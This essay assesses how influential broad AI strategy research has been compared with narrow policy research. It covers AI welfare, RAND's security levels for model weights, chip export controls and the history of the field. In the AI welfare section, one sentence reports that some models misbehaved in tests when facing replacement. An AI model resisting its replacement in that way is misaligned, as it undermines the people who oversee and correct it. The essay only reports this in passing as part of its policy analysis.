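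The table also favours work that is close to a decision, because short chains of influence are easier to trace. If an investigator has a 70% chance of finding the evidence for each link, they will trace a one-link chain 70% of the time and a four-link chain only 24% of the time. Broad research would therefore look less influential than narrow research even if the two had the same effect.

### AI welfare

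The best example in favor of broad research is AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have experiences or interests that matter morally, and how people should treat them if they might. 80,000 Hours says that researchers like Shulman and Bostrom pioneered the idea while looking for neglected issues of enormous scale, and that it is now on Anthropic's agenda.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed the civil rights of robots in 1964, so Shulman and Bostrom were not the first to consider the moral standing of machines. Their main contribution was to ask what would follow if there were a great many digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) they argued that people could copy such minds cheaply, and that some of them might benefit far more from a given resource than any human could. Giving these minds equal standing might then leave little for humans, while ignoring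 their interests could be a moral disaster.

Their next paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), was more practical. Among many other things, it recommended that the largest AI companies appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds, and that developers store enough information about their most advanced systems to reconstruct them later. Anthropic has since done something close to both. Kyle Fish joined as an AI welfare researcher in September 2024, and in November 2025 the company promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

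*Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a ten-author report from autumn 2024, seems at first to connect the theory with these decisions. It argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious or have interests of their own in the near future. It asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems, prepare policies and make somebody responsible for it. The report is much narrower than Shulman and Bostrom's question, and companies are its clear users.

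But the report came out some weeks after Fish, one of its authors, joined Anthropic, so its publication can't have caused the hire. Anthropic has also said that it supported an early project that became the basis for the report, so the company was evidently already interested in the subject.

The connection is clearer through the people than through the papers. Robert Long and Patrick Butlin, two of the report's other authors, had worked on digital minds at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Long now runs Eleos AI, a non-profit that did a welfare assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025.

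In August 2025 Anthropic let two models end conversations with persistently abusive users, mainly because of the models' possible welfare. A company has little commercial reason to let its product end conversations with customers, so this is fairly good evidence that the idea of model welfare influenced the decision. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of old models is weaker evidence, because the company also gave three other reasons for it: some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users were attached to particular models, and researchers could still learn from old ones. Any of these might have been enough, since storing the weights costs little.

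Public events also drew attention to the subject. In 2022 Google fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, after he publicly claimed that its chatbot was sentient. From then on, any company with a popular chatbot could expect questions about whether the chatbot was conscious, but companies did not all answer the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in August 2025 that research on AI welfare was premature and dangerous. Microsoft faced much the same public and sold similar products, so the difference probably came from what people inside the two companies believed.

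If Shulman and Bostrom had not written about AI welfare, there is perhaps an 85% chance that at least one major AI company would still have employed a welfare researcher by the end of 2025, because other philosophers were working on the question and Fish could have learned about it from them.

The decisions also cost little. At first they required one salary, a rarely used feature and some storage, whereas the chip controls cost companies billions of dollars. Nobody knows whether the cheaper decisions did any good, because nobody knows whether Claude has any welfare to protect.

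### Protecting model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is a good example in favor of narrow research. It covers what a company would have to do to stop different kinds of attackers from stealing a model's weights, and its stated users are company security teams and the policymakers who deal with them. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security.

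The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to an armed break-in. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. The researchers then defined five security levels, one for each class. A defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it prevents. For example, if bugging an office scored 1 for the two weakest classes and 2 for the third, protection against bugging would start at level 3.

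In the talk *Security*, level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant to protect a company that is a state's top target. The scores are rough summaries of expert opinion. RAND notes that the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about the most capable states, so the scores for the top levels are the least certain.

METR's policy director, Painter, called the report "very influential" on many companies' policies. But in the passages that METR's December 2025 comparison quotes from the twelve company policies, only Google DeepMind and Magic name RAND. Others may have borrowed the approach without saying so. G42, an Emirati company, has four numbered security levels, and xAI promises protection against a "motivated non-state actor", which is roughly RAND's level 3.

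A company can adopt the scale and still choose an undemanding level. Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for a model that gives significant help with biological and similar weapons, and level 4 for a model that can automate AI research, though it says the whole industry must take on level 4. The speaker in *Security* estimated that most leading companies had nearly finished level 2 and were moving towards level 3.

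Companies would have protected their weights to some extent anyway. According to figures RAND cites, training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while a thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture and some cheap computing power to use it. Painter adds that the companies already had deep security expertise and mainly wanted to know what others were promising. RAND's contribution was therefore a common vocabulary that lets outsiders compare promises. That vocabulary has lasted. A later RAND report extends the security levels to the protection of research ideas, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for the highest level.

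Broad research had some part in this narrow success. RAND thanks Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, and cites responsible scaling policies as a reason companies and governments need a shared understanding of security. It also notes that discussions of commercial companies often leave out high-priority attacks by states. A firm that only wanted to protect its trade secrets might have stopped at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 make most sense to someone who thinks a stolen model could endanger the public. Intelligence officials and readers of Bostrom may both believe this.

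### Research as a product and as a way to build a field

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) argues that most of the value of research comes from something other than the written product, and guesses that the share is about 80% for AI governance research. Under what he calls the product model, a funder pays for an answer to a specific question, as with research on COVID-19 vaccines. Under the field-building model, most of the value lies in experts who gain knowledge, contacts and authority, and in the junior people they train and place in jobs.

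Dafoe's main analogy is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee a dangerous arms race. But the negotiations of 1945–46 depended on things nobody could have known in advance, such as espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, and the temperament of the American negotiator. Dafoe concludes that a plan written many years ahead will almost certainly fail, but that the people who tried to write it will be better prepared.

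The chip controls fit this view. By rough estimates, removing CSET's papers alone would have had between a fifth and a third of the effect of removing both the papers and the authors who entered government. The people therefore account for two thirds to four fifths of the effect, which is close to Dafoe's figure. This agreement is weak evidence, since both numbers are guesses and some of the authors might have entered government without CSET.

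Even if Dafoe is right, his argument doesn't favour broad questions. CSET's staff became experts on the chip industry by writing narrow papers about it. Dafoe wants the field to have close connections to computer science, social science and policymaking. That requires many kinds of expertise, and people acquire most of them by studying something specific. He adds in a footnote that the product model fits better as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent and requires a written solution. Legislators are now drafting bills on frontier AI, so more of the field fits that description than in 2020.

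Dafoe was the founding director of GovAI, according to 80,000 Hours, and the head of a research centre has an interest in believing that research is valuable even when nobody uses the papers. The claim can be tested only if somebody records where the researchers went, such as Dafoe's move to Google DeepMind, and what they did in their new jobs.

### Strategy before implementation

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Luke Muehlhauser (2021) gives a reason to do the broad work first. He led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and had trouble finding enough good grants. One cause was disagreement about intermediate goals, meaning changes that would make a good long-term outcome more likely. After hundreds of hours discussing them with experienced colleagues, he had found very little consensus, even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer.

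He advised people to build skills and credibility so they could help put good ideas into practice once the goals were clearer. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* drew on Muehlhauser and Dafoe for its fuller sequence from strategy to implementation.

The chip controls did not follow this sequence, because former CSET researchers helped bring about this major policy before the field could agree on its goals. In the summer of 2021, when Muehlhauser published his post, White House staff were writing the technology strategy that preceded the controls. The government announced the controls in October 2022. That month, MichaelA and MaxRa began asking 229 people who knew the field what they thought of funding 53 possible goals. Their *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) still described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck.

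This supports the narrow side on whether research can have influence, but the broad side on whether that influence is likely to do good. Much of the dispute over the chip controls is about whether a larger American lead makes a catastrophe less likely. CSET's figures on chipmaking tools can't resolve that question, which is close to the ones on which Muehlhauser found no agreement.

Broad research may not have been able to answer it either. Muehlhauser wrote that he and others had tried for several years to provide strategic clarity, and that it was unclear whether they had much more of it than before. A commenter who had advised governments on long-term decisions thought hardly anyone had really tried. Muehlhauser replied that there had been a fair amount of unpublished work, but that it usually failed to convince people who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions.

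He also listed the research since 2015 that he had found most informative: work on AI timelines (including Cotra's report and OpenAI's studies of how models improve with scale), CSET's work on semiconductors, and Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about an economy of emulated human minds. Only the book is clearly broad, so a funder who wanted help with the widest questions had got much of it from research on narrower ones.

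### What macrostrategy had found by 2020

A year earlier, Max Daniel had asked in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research* (2020) what the field had discovered since 2015. To count, an insight had to be new and comparable to earlier ideas such as the claim that AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution and might not turn out well by default.

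Tobias Baumann answered that nothing met the standard, but that macrostrategy was still valuable because researchers had refined older ideas and made them better known. Lukas Gloor suggested several candidates, including the reduction of long-term risks from malevolent people, though he said some might date from before 2015. Stefan Schubert thought a shortage of recent insights could reflect well on the field, because good early researchers would have found the big ideas quickly.

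Cotra disliked the phrase "major insights". She expected later progress to be less dramatic, and said that better analysis of AI timelines and of how suddenly AI might advance had helped her decide where Open Philanthropy's money should go. She was describing her own work at a funder, but she had also just written the report on timelines.

Daniel eventually agreed that there had been no single discovery of the kind he asked about. He saw three broader developments: more careful work on whether philanthropists should save their money for later, less emphasis on a very short list of top causes, and attention to a greater variety of AI risks. He was unsure how much macrostrategy research had caused them.

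Somebody had proposed "We should build an AI policy field" as an insight. Daniel agreed that this idea had dramatically changed where people put their resources, but he thought it was more like a chief executive's strategic judgement than a research finding. If he was right, Open Philanthropy's decision to fund CSET owed more to good judgement about an obvious gap than to any discovery.

Five years may have been too short for a fair test. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, pointed out that a half-serious suggestion can take several years to become an idea that most of a field accepts. AI welfare is an example. Shulman and Bostrom were writing about it around the time of these answers, but none of the answers mentioned it. 80,000 Hours now lists it first among macrostrategy's successes, though it would still have failed Daniel's test of novelty.

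Daniel preferred narrow research with no immediate user, an option that a simple choice between broad and narrow leaves out. He would rather have ten thorough studies of small questions than ten shallow attempts at one big practical question, even if eight of the ten studies proved useless, because other people could build on the remaining two. For example, economic historians who estimated past growth probably did not expect their figures to appear in arguments about how suddenly AI might transform the economy. Careful studies would also be more likely to persuade governments and large firms, which are less willing than effective altruists to act on a hunch that something is 30% likely.

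### Whether broad research was necessary or only came first

Broad research could still deserve credit for the narrow successes if it led people to those problems and trained them. The best evidence is Jason Matheny, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, CSET and the White House before becoming president of RAND, where he co-wrote an interim version of the report on model weights. Flynn, Christiano and Karnofsky had also thought about the long-run effects of AI before doing narrower work on chips and safety policies.

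But Matheny also spent nearly a decade at IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and directed it for three years. That explains his standing with national security officials better than his time in Oxford does. The same few people also appear in several cases, which makes the cases weaker evidence than if each had involved different people.

Many decision-makers had their own reasons to act, apart from the research. The table gives rough chances that, without the broad research on advanced AI, nothing comparable would have existed by the end of 2025. The estimates assume the same companies would still have built the same models.

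| Outcome | Other reasons for wanting it | Chance of nothing comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls aimed at AI chips | Military and economic rivalry with China | 15% |
| Compute thresholds in law | Public alarm after ChatGPT, and a wish to spare small developers | 20% |
| A bill requiring chip location checks | Smuggling | 25% |
| A shared scale for the security of weights | Trade secrets and foreign espionage | 40% |
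| At least ten company policies that tie capabilities to safeguards | Government pressure and publicity | 65% |
| A welfare researcher at a major AI company | Public curiosity about chatbots | 65% |

Broad research probably mattered least where national security officials already wanted to act. It was harder to replace where nobody powerful had an ordinary reason to want the result, as with promising to stop training a model or considering the model's own interests. Anthropic was the first large developer to act on both, and many of its founders and staff already took such arguments seriously. The windfall clause would cost companies far more, and sympathetic staff were not enough to get it adopted.

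The assumption about the companies matters a lot because Anthropic and OpenAI might not exist without the broad research. Someone could drop the assumption and credit Bostrom and Yudkowsky with Anthropic's safety policy because their ideas helped to inspire the company, but by the same reasoning they would share the blame for the race that made the policy necessary.

The order of events is almost no help in deciding whether broad research was necessary. Suppose the chance that it was necessary for some success starts at 40%. If it was necessary, it must have come first. If it wasn't, it would still have come first in perhaps 90% of cases, because people were speculating about superhuman machines decades before any government had an AI policy. Learning that it came first raises the chance only to 43%:

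0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 43%

Independent discovery would be much better evidence. If the broad research was necessary, there might be a 5% chance that a group with no contact with it would make the same proposal at about the same time. If it was not necessary, that chance might be 40%. Finding such a group would therefore reduce the probability that the broad research was necessary from 40% to 8%. The first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and SMIC are close to an independent discovery of chip controls in general, but not of controls aimed at AI. For company safety policies, the nearest equivalent is ordinary risk management, which nuclear engineers developed without macrostrategy. It might eventually have led AI companies to adopt safety frameworks based on estimated risk, but probably not to promise to halt at particular capabilities.

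Records from the time could show who chose the problems. If CSET's first research plans or Open Philanthropy's internal notes on the grant cite the danger of transformative AI as a reason to work on chips, broad research probably influenced the choice. If they mention only competition with China, any defence think tank might have chosen the same topic.

The effect of training is harder to separate from the effect of selection, because people who already care about AI apply to institutes that study it. Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected would test fellowships as well as grants. If both groups held similar jobs in government and AI companies five years later, the programme mostly picked people who would have got those jobs anyway.

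Researchers who did the narrow work could also say which broad research they relied on. If most of them name *Superintelligence* and older essays, the field may have needed broad research only up to about 2014, as Schubert's answer suggests. If they name work from the past few years, defenders of broad research have a stronger case for more funding now.
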